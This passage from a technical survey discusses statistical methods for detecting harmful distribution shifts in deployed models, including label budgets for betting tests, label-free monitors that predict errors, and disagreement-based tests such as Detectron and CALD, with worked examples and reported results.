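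Rarely labelling outputs on which the judge is confident can make a betting test very slow, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. The bettor's wealth must never become negative, so the worst possible outcome limits every bet, even if it never happens. Suppose the test is for a harm rate above 5%, and the judge gives some outputs a harm score of 0.95. If the operator labels only 2% of these, a labelled output that turns out to be harmless gives a harm estimate of $Z=0.95-0.95/0.02\approx-46.6$. The bettor can then stake so little that, at a true harm rate of 10%, reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least 2,800 outputs on average. If the operator labels half of these outputs, this minimum falls to 60. When testing for harm, the operator should therefore often label outputs that the judge is confident are harmful.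 Outputs that the judge is confident are harmless don't limit the bets, because finding that one is harmful can only raise the bettor's wealth.

Zhou and colleagues studied how to test whether an update makes a language model more accurate. The usual labeling design, which minimizes the variance, needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their design labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the prediction, and it needed the fewest labels of the methods they compared.

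A uniform random sample is still a good default. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) reran an earlier experiment on a post-election survey and found that uniform sampling gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than an equal mix of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling. Results on three other datasets were similar. Uniform sampling also avoids the very small sampling probabilities that cause problems in betting tests.

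When the model changes rather than the data, one can skip labeling the outputs that stay the same. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) compares an old model with its replacement on the same inputs. Where both give the same answer, their losses are equal, so only disagreements can affect the difference in risk. Labeling a sample of the disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for uniform labeling. The method doesn't work for open-ended text scored by a judge, because two answers are rarely identical.

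The "true" labels must also be correct. Many companies get them from a strong AI judge, which its provider may change without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Changes in the product can't affect these scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. The check correctly attributed an unannounced version change to the judge in all 60 runs. It costs little, but people must first label the examples.

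### When to buy labels

The methods so far spread labels over the whole monitoring period. An operator could instead save money while all seems well and label intensively when something looks wrong. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how much the inputs (covariates), which are free to observe, can help with that timing. In Cao's scheme, a shift in the inputs can trigger labeling, but only the labels can trigger an alarm. A benign shift may therefore waste money on labels, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee on false alarms.

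In the example from the last section, where the risk rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and the limit is 0.04, a restarted test needed about 340 steps with every output labeled. If the operator labels a random 1% instead, collecting 340 labels takes 34,000 steps. A rule that starts intensive labeling after a few bad results can do much better, but it first has to wait for a label. If the budget in normal times is a fraction $b$ of outputs, Cao proves that any rule based only on past labels has a worst-case delay of at least about

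$$\frac{\ln A}{h(r)}+\frac1b.$$

Here $h(r)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between losses at the new risk $r$ and losses at the limit, and the probability of a false alarm in the first $m$ steps is at most $m/A$. In the example, with $A=100{,}000$ and $b=0.01$, the total is about 340 + 100 = 440 steps. A rule that monitors the inputs can remove the second term if the harmful change also shifts the inputs.

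In simulations, the extra delay of the label-based rules was 33 to 39 times $1/b$. As the budget shrank, the delay of the fastest label-based rule rose from 4,692 steps to 20,601, while that of the input-triggered rule stayed near 1,300.

Cao also took models trained on Californian census data and tested them in other states. The table shows results for a model that predicts commute times, with a budget of 1%. The hybrid rule splits the budget between the two approaches. For the last two columns, Cao changed the losses without changing the inputs, and cut off each run after 200,000 steps.

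| What triggers labeling | Mean delay, harmful input shifts | Mean delay, inputs unchanged | Runs without an alarm, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 838–1,029 | 191,466 | 411 |
| Past labels | over 4 times as long | 11,052 | 0 |
| Either (hybrid) | about the same as for inputs | 18,634 | 0 |

Monitoring inputs therefore helps a lot, but only when harmful changes show up in them. The hybrid looks like the sensible choice for anyone who can't rule out harmful changes that don't. Monitoring inputs helps less at larger labeling budgets, since the wait of $1/b$ is only ten steps if the operator already labels a tenth of the outputs.

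However, the input-triggered rule also requests many labels when a shift is harmless. On a second task, predicting income, the inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in DC. The rule still requested about 99.8% of the labels in DC, because the label budget applies only to data that resemble the source. An operator whose inputs often change harmlessly would need a separate cap on label requests, which would slow alarms when it took effect.

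### Betting on the predictions themselves

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, bet directly on predicted labels instead of using them to improve an estimate. At each step, they fit a small predictor to the current labeled batch, apply it to the unlabeled inputs and compute a score $K_0$ that is higher when the predictor gives more inputs the label 1, say "harmful". They then repeat the whole procedure on $M$ datasets drawn from the null distribution, which gives scores $K_1,\dots,K_M$. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by

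$$\frac{(M+1)K_0}{K_0+K_1+\dots+K_M}.$$

For example, if the real data score 12 and three null datasets score 8, 10 and 10, the multiplier is 4 × 12/40 = 1.2. If the null is true, the real dataset is another draw from the same distribution as the null datasets. Its expected share of the total score is $1/(M+1)$, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1, no matter how inaccurate the predictor is.

By itself, this multiplier tests only the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. To draw a conclusion about the labels, Tenzer and colleagues have to assume one of two kinds of shift. The first is a label shift, where a change in the inputs must come from a change in how common the labels are. The second is a concept shift that leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged, so any difference must be in the relation between inputs and labels.

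If the input $X$ is a judge's verdict and the label $Y$ is the truth, label shift means that the judge's error rates stay the same, which is a strong assumption for a monitor. If users take up a new topic on which the judge flags more harmless outputs, the bettor's wealth can grow even though harm is no more common. The corrected estimate would remove these extra flags on average, because the true labels mark those outputs as harmless.

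The method also requires access to the null distribution. Few operators know it exactly, and estimating it from old data raises the false alarm bound by the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all the data so far. This distance grows with time. If the true harm rate is 6% and the estimate is 5%, the distance is about 0.5 after 1,000 labels, so the bound guarantees little. The method therefore suits a short comparison better than years of monitoring.

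In return, the test can use weak predictions. In simulations with 15 labels per step, where the share of positive labels rose from 50% to 52%, it helped most when the inputs were weakly correlated with the labels (0.3) and there were 30 unlabeled inputs per step. It also added power when the researchers compared two language models on math problems, with a third model as judge. They recommend splitting the stake at each step between this bet and others, including one on corrected estimates. Including their bet made the combined test more powerful, but the test's false alarm guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind every bet are true.

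## Monitoring without labels by predicting errors

All the methods so far use at least a few true labels from deployment. Without labels, a test can limit false alarms and still detect harm only if its users assume something about how inputs relate to errors.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay, and is wrong about 10% of them. In one world, nothing changes after release. In another, a recession begins: the same kinds of people apply in the same proportions, but many more of them default, and the model is wrong about 40%. A test without labels can use the applications and anything one can compute from them, including the model's predictions, its confidence and its internal activations. All of these have the same distribution in both worlds, so

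$$\Pr(\text{alarm in the recession})=\Pr(\text{alarm if nothing changes})\le\alpha.$$

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test has at most a 5% chance of ever detecting the recession, no matter how much data or which statistic it uses. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument about any function of the inputs alone.

The difficulty remains when the inputs do change. In the earlier example of overlapping clouds, the classifier was built for a source in which class 1 makes up 25% of cases, and its error rate there is 12.7%. Suppose that three quarters of the points come from the right-hand cloud instead of one quarter. If this is a label shift, the error rate rises to 26.0%. If it is a covariate shift, each point keeps its old probability of belonging to class 1, and the error rate rises to only 18.0%. Under a tolerance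 of ten points, the label shift is harmful and the covariate shift is benign, although the inputs have the same distribution in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Even someone who knows the whole source distribution and the exact distribution of the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation $P_T(Y\mid X)$. It follows that no one method works for every type of shift. (South Dakota and Washington, DC, whose inputs differed from California's by similar amounts while Cao's income model got worse in one and better in the other, come close to being a real example.)

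Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested the two-worlds argument in an experiment in *When to Trust a PFN*. They studied tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of synthetic tables and can then label new rows of a real table without further training. Their detector uses disagreement to look for harmful changes in unlabeled batches of data. To create a concept shift, they swapped the class labels in ten datasets and left the inputs unchanged. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points.

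On nine of the ten datasets, the detector's AUROC (the probability that it rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one) stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, the AUROC stayed at 0.56 even though accuracy fell by 98 points. On Covertype, the remaining dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the way the researchers drew the batches had slightly altered the inputs.

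They also changed the proportions of the classes, which barely affected accuracy. This time the inputs changed too, and the detector's AUROC was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. The detector therefore responded strongly to shifts that did little harm and hardly at all to shifts that severely reduced accuracy. The same argument applies to concept shifts less extreme than swapping all the labels.

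### Tracking the inputs that look hard

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by training a second model to predict the errors of the first. This can be easier than the original task. If a model does badly mainly on one recognizable group of inputs, the error predictor only has to recognize that group. Their procedure has four steps:

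1. Use half of the labeled holdout to train an error predictor, which estimates the model's loss on an input from the input alone.
2. On the other half, choose two cutoffs. One separates high true losses from low ones, and the other determines which inputs the monitor flags because their predicted loss is high. Consider only pairs of cutoffs for which fewer than 20% of the flagged examples have a low true loss, and pick the pair that flags the largest share of the high-loss examples.
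3. After release, run the error predictor on every input and track the share that it flags.
4. Convert this share into a lower bound on how common high losses have been, and raise an alarm if the bound exceeds an upper bound on their share at the source plus the tolerance.

The null hypothesis is that the share of high losses, averaged over time, has not risen by more than the tolerance. If every loss is 0 or 1, this is the usual null hypothesis about the running risk.

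The fourth step contains the assumption. Write $H$ for the event that an input has a high loss and $F$ for the event that the monitor flags it. Let $P_0$ be the probability of an event at the source, and $\bar P_t$ its average probability over the first $t$ steps of deployment. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar P_t(H)&=\bar P_t(F,\,H)+\bar P_t(\text{not }F,\,H)\\
&\ge\bar P_t(F,\,H)\\
&=\bar P_t(F)-\bar P_t(F,\,\text{not }H)\\
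&\ge\bar P_t(F)-P_0(F,\,\text{not }H).
\end{aligned}$$

The first three lines hold for any shift. The second discards the high losses that the monitor failed to flag, and the third rewrites the correctly flagged ones as all flags minus the false ones. Nobody can count false flags in deployment without labels, so the fourth line substitutes their share at the source. That step needs what the paper calls Assumption 4.1: at every time $t$,

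$$\bar P_t(F,\,\text{not }H)\le P_0(F,\,\text{not }H).$$

Inputs flagged as hard that turn out to be easy must not make up a larger share of all inputs in deployment than at the source. If this holds, the monitor can estimate the two remaining terms, the first by counting flags and the second from the labeled holdout. A confidence sequence for the flags then gives the same kind of false alarm guarantee as monitoring with labels.

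### What breaks the assumption

Suppose the lender's model is wrong about most applicants with irregular incomes, and the error predictor has learned to flag them. The table shows the source and two possible shifts. In the first, more people with irregular incomes apply. In the second, the lender advertises to teachers whose schools pay them only in term time. Their incomes also look irregular, so the error predictor flags them, but the model correctly predicts that they will repay.

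| Share of all applicants | Source | More irregular incomes | More teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, model wrong | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Flagged, model right (false flags) | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Not flagged, model wrong | 2% | 1.7% | 2% |
| True risk | 10% | 21.7% | 10% |
| Lower bound (all flags minus 2%) | 8% | 23% | 23% |

With a tolerance of five points, the alarm line is 15%. The share of flags is 25% in both shifts, so the monitor can't distinguish them. Given enough applicants, it raises an alarm in both cases, and the alarm for the teachers is false.

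The assumption also fails in the first shift, where false flags rise from 2% to 5% of all inputs, although four out of five flags are still correct. Because the assumption limits false flags as a share of *all* inputs, growth in a group that the model handles badly is enough to break it, whereas Amoukou and colleagues argue that a substantial rise in false flags would require a shift aimed at the rare inputs that look hard but are easy. Here the lower bound is only 1.3 points too high, and the alarm is still correct.

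In their experiments, Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held about half the time and violations were often smaller than 0.01. A violation of 0.01 has at most the effect of lowering the tolerance by 0.01, so a user with a tolerance of 0.05 can probably accept it. A user with zero tolerance has only the statistical safety margins to offset it.

Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. It rules out cases like the teachers, where flags become more common but errors don't. It still allows cases like the recession, where errors increase without an increase in flags. The lower bound then remains true, but the monitor raises no alarm.

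### A more sensitive version

The bound ignores high losses that the monitor doesn't flag, while the alarm line includes them. In the example, the bound starts at 8% and has to climb past 15%, so flags must rise by seven points instead of five. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a second test, which compares the bound only with the source share of inputs that are both flagged and high-loss. Leaving out the margins for sampling error, it raises an alarm when

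$$\bar P_t(F)-P_0(F,\,\text{not }H)>P_0(F,\,H)+\varepsilon.$$

The two source terms add up to $P_0(F)$, so this is the same as

$$\bar P_t(F)>P_0(F)+\varepsilon.$$

The second test thus checks whether flags have become more common by more than the tolerance. Labels are needed to train the error predictor and choose the cutoffs, but only the assumption links a rise in flags to a rise in errors. The guarantee is also narrower, since it covers only errors among flagged inputs. If those errors rise while errors on other inputs fall by more, an alarm is correct under the second test's null hypothesis but false for a user who cares about the overall risk.

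### Why a ranking is enough

A simpler approach would be to average the predicted losses and use them in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test as if they were true losses. This "plug-in" test needs the predictions to have the right size, which weak predictors rarely achieve. A predictor that explains little of the variation in losses predicts something close to the average loss for every input.

In the lender's case, such a predictor might give flagged applicants a loss of 0.28 and everyone else 0.08. Its average prediction at the source is then 0.10, which equals the true risk. When flagged applicants grow from 10% to 25% of the total, the average prediction rises only to 0.13, while the true risk rises to 0.217. With a tolerance of 0.05, the plug-in test never raises the alarm. The predictor still ranks applicants correctly, though, because flagged applicants are riskier than the rest. The share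 of flagged applicants rises by 15 points no matter how close the two predicted values are.

Amoukou and colleagues tested error predictors on four tabular datasets. The predictors explained less than 30% of the variance in the losses, but their flags still caught between 40% and 90% of high-loss examples, depending on the predictor. After shifts, the proportion of flags that were false was nearly always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

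Garg and colleagues use a similar count to estimate accuracy. Their method, ATC, picks a confidence cutoff such that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate. The share of new inputs below that cutoff then estimates the new error rate. In their experiments, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, and its estimate is correct only if false flags and missed errors are equal in number. In the lender's table, a cutoff that produced those flags would give an estimated error rate of 25% after both shifts, although the true rate after one of them is 10%.

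### How well the error predictor works

Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 synthetic shifts from data on house prices, bicycle rentals, home-equity credit and health. They removed part of each training set, such as 80% of the examples with above-median values of some feature, so that the model would do badly on such cases, and then gradually reintroduced them in deployment. The census experiment used natural shifts. A model trained on 2014 data from one US state predicted who earned more than $50,000 in the other states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018.

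The table gives the results of the second test and the plug-in test at zero tolerance. The false discovery proportion is the share of alarms that were false, which differs from the false alarm rate.

| Data | Test | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shifts | Share of flags | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic shifts | Plug-in | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| US census | Share of flags | 0.48 | 0.019 |
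| US census | Plug-in | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The comparison on synthetic shifts somewhat overstates the new test's advantage. Amoukou and colleagues counted a shift as harmful for each test if that test raised an alarm when given the true losses. This made 2,971 shifts harmful for the test based on flags but only 1,218 for the plug-in test. Having more harmful shifts to detect lowers a test's false discovery proportion, even if the test is equally prone to false alarms. Applying the average results to these totals gives false alarms on roughly 7% of benign shifts for the test based on flags and 9% for the plug-in test, a much smaller difference than that between their false discovery proportions of 0.11 and 0.41.

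The census comparison is fairer because any rise in the model's error rate counted as harmful for both tests. The plug-in test detected only 1% of harmful shifts. The test based on flags detected 48%, on average about 430 observations after the shift began.

To a user, a power of 0.48 means that an alarm deserves attention but silence says little. In this experiment 98% of alarms were correct, yet the monitor missed more than half of the harmful shifts. Suppose that a user thinks a shift is as likely to be harmful as benign, and the monitor stays silent. If false alarms are very rare, the probability of harm falls from 50% only to

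$$\frac{0.52}{0.52+1}\approx34\%.$$

Some of the missed shifts were probably too small to matter, since any rise in error counted. But if such a monitor raises no alarm, a hospital cannot take that as evidence that its model still works. The first test, which covers the overall share of high losses, had an even lower false discovery proportion on the census data (0.004) but much less power.

An experiment on celebrity portraits shows how much missing labels can delay detection. An image classifier did badly on blond men, and the researchers began adding more of them after about 5,000 images. The test of the average loss detected the change quickly with true losses, but its plug-in version took much longer. The difference between having and not having true losses was much smaller for the test based on flags.

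### Models that update themselves

Test-time adaptation methods keep training a model after release on the unlabeled inputs it receives. One such method, TENT, adjusts a few of a network's parameters after each batch to make its predictions more confident. Adaptation can keep a model accurate for longer when the data shift, but it can also make the model worse. In the extreme case, the model ends up giving every input the same label.

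Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use flags to monitor models that are updated at test time. Their null hypothesis compares the running risk of the whole series of updated models with the source risk of the original one. Their proxy is the model's own uncertainty, $1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$, rather than a trained error predictor. Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, so a model that is 70% sure has an uncertainty of 0.3. The monitor flags inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a cutoff.

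Updating the model can change the scale of its uncertainties. TENT, for example, makes a network more confident over time, so a monitor with a fixed cutoff would flag fewer inputs, whether or not the network was right. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the new model on the same 1,000 labeled source examples after every update and choose the cutoff that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

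They also weaken the assumption. In the notation above, they require that at every time $t$,

$$\bar P_t(F,\,\text{not }H)\le P_0(F,\,\text{not }H)+\bar P_t(\text{not }F,\,H).$$

False flags may now become more common, as long as the errors that the monitor misses make up for them. For losses of 0 or 1, one can rearrange this inequality into the statement that the lower bound doesn't exceed the running risk. No weaker assumption would keep the bound correct, but the assumption also gives no independent reason to believe the bound. (For losses between 0 and 1, the paper needs a further step. The average loss is at least $\tau$ times the share of losses above $\tau$, which makes the bound looser, so the paper also offers a test of that share alone.)

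Their experiments used four adaptation methods, a tolerance of 0.05 and a permitted false alarm rate of 20%. The monitor raised no alarm on unshifted photographs or on satellite images from 2015–2017, where the risk rose steadily but remained within the tolerance. When the researchers added heavy noise to the photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected the harmful shift in American yearbook portraits, where the models were trained on pictures taken before 1970 and tested on later ones.

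When the noise increased gradually, the bound stayed close to the one computed with true labels, so the lack of labels delayed the alarm only a little. The plug-in test, which averages the uncertainties as if they were losses, again worked badly and missed the harmful shift in all but one case. In the wider comparison, it also raised a false alarm on unshifted photographs with one of the adaptation methods.

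Schirmer and colleagues report that Assumption 4.1 failed in nearly every setting they tried, and that Amoukou's test missed the heavy noise in three of five cases. The comparison is a little unfair to Amoukou's test, because Schirmer and colleagues replaced its trained error predictor with the model's uncertainty, and the test was designed for models that don't change. The weaker assumption usually held after the first few batches, but it failed throughout for the unadapted network under heavy noise, where the cutoff stayed fixed. The shift was harmful in that case, but the failure suggests caution about using the version with the weaker assumption on ordinary models.

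The monitor also raised an alarm soon after the model itself broke down, in a test where TENT's learning rate was so high that the network soon gave every image the same label. This is surprising because the monitor depends on the network's own confidence. The labeled source examples probably explain the result, since a broken network gets most of those wrong too and the new cutoff then flags almost everything. An operator could also detect this kind of failure just by checking the updated model's accuracy on the source examples.

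Uncertainty isn't always a good proxy for error. For two methods that adapt only the last layer of the network, uncertainty varied too little between inputs, and the alarm failed even under severe shifts. The input's distance from the typical example of its predicted class worked better. Schirmer and colleagues discovered this because they had the true labels, which an operator choosing a proxy would not have.

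Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of their alarm that also requires the model's confidence to drop. Across 15 datasets, this raised the average rate at which the alarm correctly stayed silent on benign shifts from 0.50 to 0.83, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. It did not help with data from a bank's marketing campaign, where the model became much less confident although its accuracy fell by only about four points. They also warn that an overconfident model can suppress a correct alarm.

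### Checking the assumption with occasional labels

An operator can check whether the assumption holds by occasionally labeling some outputs. This works well after an alarm. In the lender's example, the model is correct for 20% of flagged applicants if the irregular incomes have simply become more common, and for 68% if the teachers have arrived. An operator who learns the true outcome for 20 flagged applicants, and counts the alarm as false if the model was correct for nine or more, will confuse the two cases only about 1% of the time. The operator can then use the label-free test to decide when to collect labels.

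The check is harder if the monitor raises no alarm. Labels for flagged inputs alone would not reveal a rise in errors among the rest, so the operator has to label a random sample of all inputs. But that sample measures the risk directly, so the operator could use its labels to run a test whose guarantee doesn't need the assumption, and use predicted errors only to speed up detection, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

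A successful check also covers only the period the labels come from, but the assumption has to hold at every step. A recession could break it the day after an audit, for example. Watching the inputs between audits doesn't solve this problem, because a harmful change can leave the inputs as they were. Cao's lower bound on the detection delay then applies even to rules that use the inputs to decide when to label. An operator who labels one output in 1,000 may then wait about 1,000 outputs for the first label after the change.

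When labels arrive late, a lender can check the assumption only on loans old enough to have them, but it needs the label-free test for newer loans.

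## Learned tests based on disagreement between models

Another way to work without labels is to check whether the training data determine the right answers for the new inputs. Suppose hardly any of the lender's past applicants were self-employed. Two models could then fit the past loans equally well even if one approved most self-employed applicants and the other rejected most of them. A test can look for such gaps by training new models to agree with the deployed model on the old data and disagree with it on the new inputs. If this is easy to do, the test raises an alarm.

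These tests have to train models to disagree, because models trained in the usual way can agree even where they are wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network to find cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Its accuracy fell from 93% at the hospitals it was trained on to 81% at another hospital. They then trained several such networks from different random starts and tested whether these disagreed more often at the new hospital. With 50 images, this test detected the shift only 13% of the time. Their own test, the Detectron, trains networks to disagree, and it detected the shift 96% of the time.

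### PQ learning

The Detectron grew out of PQ learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced in 2020. (P and Q are the source and target distributions.) A PQ learner may decline to answer. It has to ensure, with high probability, that

$$\text{share of source inputs it rejects}+\text{share of target inputs it gets wrong}\le\epsilon.$$

Rejecting everything would avoid all errors but push the first term to 1. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

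1. Train a model $h$ that fits the labeled source examples perfectly.
2. Search for another model that agrees with $h$ on the source examples and disagrees with it on as many unlabeled target inputs as possible.
3. Reject the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat the search on the rest.
4. Stop when no model can disagree with $h$ on more than a small share of what remains.

Once the search fails, $h$ must be right on nearly all the inputs it still labels. If $h$ were wrong on many of them, the true labeling rule, which agrees with $h$ on the source examples, would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have found that rule or a model that disagrees with $h$ even more. This argument works only if the labeling rule is noise-free, is the same in source and target, and belongs to the class of models searched.

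Ginsberg and colleagues list several obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. It handles only two classes, assumes a perfect search and has no protection against overfitting. It also heavily penalizes errors on source examples by copying each example as many times as there are examples, which turns 10,000 examples into 100 million.

### How the Detectron works

The Detectron receives a small batch of $m$ unlabeled inputs. It starts from a copy of the deployed model $f$ and trains it further, on the source examples and the new inputs together, to minimize

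$$\sum_{\text{source}}-\ln g_y(x)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{new}}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\ne f(x)}-\ln g_c(x).$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes and $g_c(x)$ is the probability the new model gives to class $c$. The first sum is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards correct answers. The second is the disagreement loss, which is lowest when the new model spreads its probability evenly over every class except the one $f$ chose. With two classes, this amounts to training on flipped labels. Maximizing cross-entropy on $f$'s answers would be unstable, because that loss has no upper limit. For models such as decision trees, which don't learn by gradient descent, the Detectron instead adds each new input to the training data $N-1$ times, once with each label other than $f$'s, and gives each copy a weight of $1/(N-1)$.

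The weight $\lambda$ is $1/(m+1)$, which is small enough that the model should never misclassify a source example in order to disagree on new inputs. If each correct source example earns a reward of 1 and each disagreement on a new input earns $\lambda$, then with ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them earns 10/11, which is less than the reward for a single source example.

However, the actual loss depends on probabilities, not counts. Suppose there are two classes and the model is 99% sure of its answer on each of the ten new inputs. Moving all ten to 60% for the other class lowers the weighted loss by 3.7. Misclassifying a source example by letting the probability of its true label fall from 90% to 40% raises the loss by only 0.8. The total loss would therefore still fall if the model made four such mistakes to produce the ten disagreements. The safeguard that matters is thus probably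 the rule that training stops if the new model's performance on held-out source data drops by more than 5%.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) identified another flaw in the loss in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. With more than two classes, minimizing the loss does not always maximize disagreement. Suppose similar inputs occur in both source and target, and let $a$ be the total weight on keeping the old answer and $b$ the total weight on changing it. The new model should change its answer as soon as $b>a$. But the loss is lowest when the old answer has probability $a/(a+b)$ and the other $N-1$ classes share the rest equally, so the old answer remains the most probable until $b>(N-1)a$. With ten classes, the weight on changing the answer must be more than nine times the weight on keeping it.

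This reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false alarms, because the Detectron uses the same flawed loss to set its threshold. The flaw only arises with more than two classes. Marchant and colleagues propose a corrected loss, which gave the test more power on heart disease data with five classes.

A single new model may reveal only some of the possible disagreements with $f$. The Detectron therefore trains up to five in a row, each on the inputs where all earlier ones agreed with $f$. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one of these models disagrees with $f$.

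A flexible network can eventually learn to disagree about any data, even source data, so the test statistic has to be compared with its values there. Before deployment, Ginsberg and colleagues run the whole procedure 100 times on batches of unseen source inputs, each the same size as the batch they will later test. They set the alarm threshold at the level that 95% of these runs stay below. Training also has to stop early, because after too many steps the disagreement rate approaches 100% on both source and target data, and the test can't distinguish them.

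The test measures disagreement on the same inputs that the new models trained on. The comparison is still fair because the calibration runs do the same. Splitting a batch of ten into five inputs for training and five for measurement would leave very little data for either.

A second version of the test averages the probabilities from $f$ and the new models and measures how spread out the averaged probabilities are (their entropy). It compares these entropies with those from the calibration runs. This version can detect uncertainty that does not change the predicted label.

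### Results with very few inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues used three benchmarks:

- Camelyon17 is the collection of tissue images described above.
- The heart disease data train a model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and test it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The AUROC of a model built from decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70.
- CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77%, although the pictures look much the same.

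The table gives the power of the better version of the Detectron at a false alarm rate of 5%, with the best competing method in brackets.

| New inputs | Camelyon17 | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 (0.42) | 0.45 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.33) |
| 20 | 1.00 (0.62) | 0.88 (0.51) | 0.56 (0.52) |
| 50 | 1.00 (0.89) | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.92 (0.74) |

The Detectron's results on tissue images are impressive. With ten labels, no test of the error rate could reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 93% to 81%, since the expected number of errors rises only from 0.7 to 1.9. The Detectron can do better because it responds to how unfamiliar the images are, and the images from the new hospital have visibly higher contrast. With ten or twenty inputs from CIFAR-10.1, where the difference is hard to see, its lead over an ordinary ensemble of networks is within the margin of error, as each figure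 comes from 100 random batches.

There is some evidence that the inputs the models disagree about first are more likely to be ones that $f$ gets wrong. On the photographs, accuracy on the inputs where all models still agreed rose as the researchers added models.

### What the 5% covers

Ginsberg and colleagues set the threshold using only runs on source data, so the 5% is the false alarm rate when nothing has changed. A harmless shift can trigger the alarm more often than that, although they describe their null hypothesis as if it covered every distribution to which the model generalizes.

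As a simplified example, suppose that the new models disagree with $f$ on 30% of source inputs, that a benign shift raises this to 40%, and that the inputs are independent. With batches of ten, the alarm goes off when there are at least six disagreements, which happens 4.7% of the time on source data and 17% of the time after the benign shift. With batches of 50, the threshold is 21 disagreements, and the rates are 4.8% and 44%. More data leads to more alarms after a benign shift because the test gets better at detecting a harmless difference.

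The paper's theorem has the same limit, since it can show that the source and target distributions differ but not whether accuracy has changed. Suppose we fix one rival model in advance and count its disagreements with $f$ on ten fresh source inputs and ten fresh target inputs. If the two distributions are equal, the counts tie at least 17.6% of the time and each is otherwise equally likely to be larger, so the target count is larger with probability at most 41%. If the true probability is higher than that, the distributions must differ.

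The model got worse in all three benchmarks, so they can't be used to check whether a test ignores harmless shifts. A test that detected every change in the data, harmful or not, would score perfectly on them. Ginsberg's digits with blacked-out corners would be a natural addition, since that shift is easy to detect and nearly harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues did include benign shifts when they adapted the idea to tabular foundation models. Their detector, CALD, trains only the last part of the model for 50 steps to change its original answers on a new batch while staying correct on a fixed set of labeled source examples. CALD then measures the loss on those source examples. If the new inputs resemble the source, the two goals conflict and the loss stays high. If they don't, the model can change its answers on them with little effect on the source examples, so CALD raises an alarm when the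 loss is unusually low.

CALD was tested on seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. Under the benign shifts, accuracy improved or fell by at most 4.8 points. The table shows average results for batches of 128 inputs and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The monitored models were two foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN.

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
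| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence of the predictions | 95% | 55% |
| Comparison of distributions (MMD) | 94% | 83% |

CALD beats a plain comparison of distributions and is only modestly better than checking the model's confidence, but even its better version raises alarms on benign shifts at more than eight times the nominal rate. Some of these alarms are defensible, since accuracy on one dataset fell by 4.4 points, which a stricter user would call harmful. Others are not, such as those on a dataset about the readmission of diabetes patients, where CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time even though accuracy improved by 2.3 points after the shift.

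Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that a shift of the inputs lowers accuracy exactly when it moves more of them into the region where the model makes mistakes. CALD's statistic responds to changes everywhere, including among inputs the model handles well. They conclude that no monitor of this type can respond to harm alone. They also used known shifted data to choose a training setting for each dataset, which their guarantee on false alarms doesn't allow, though a fixed setting gave similar average results.

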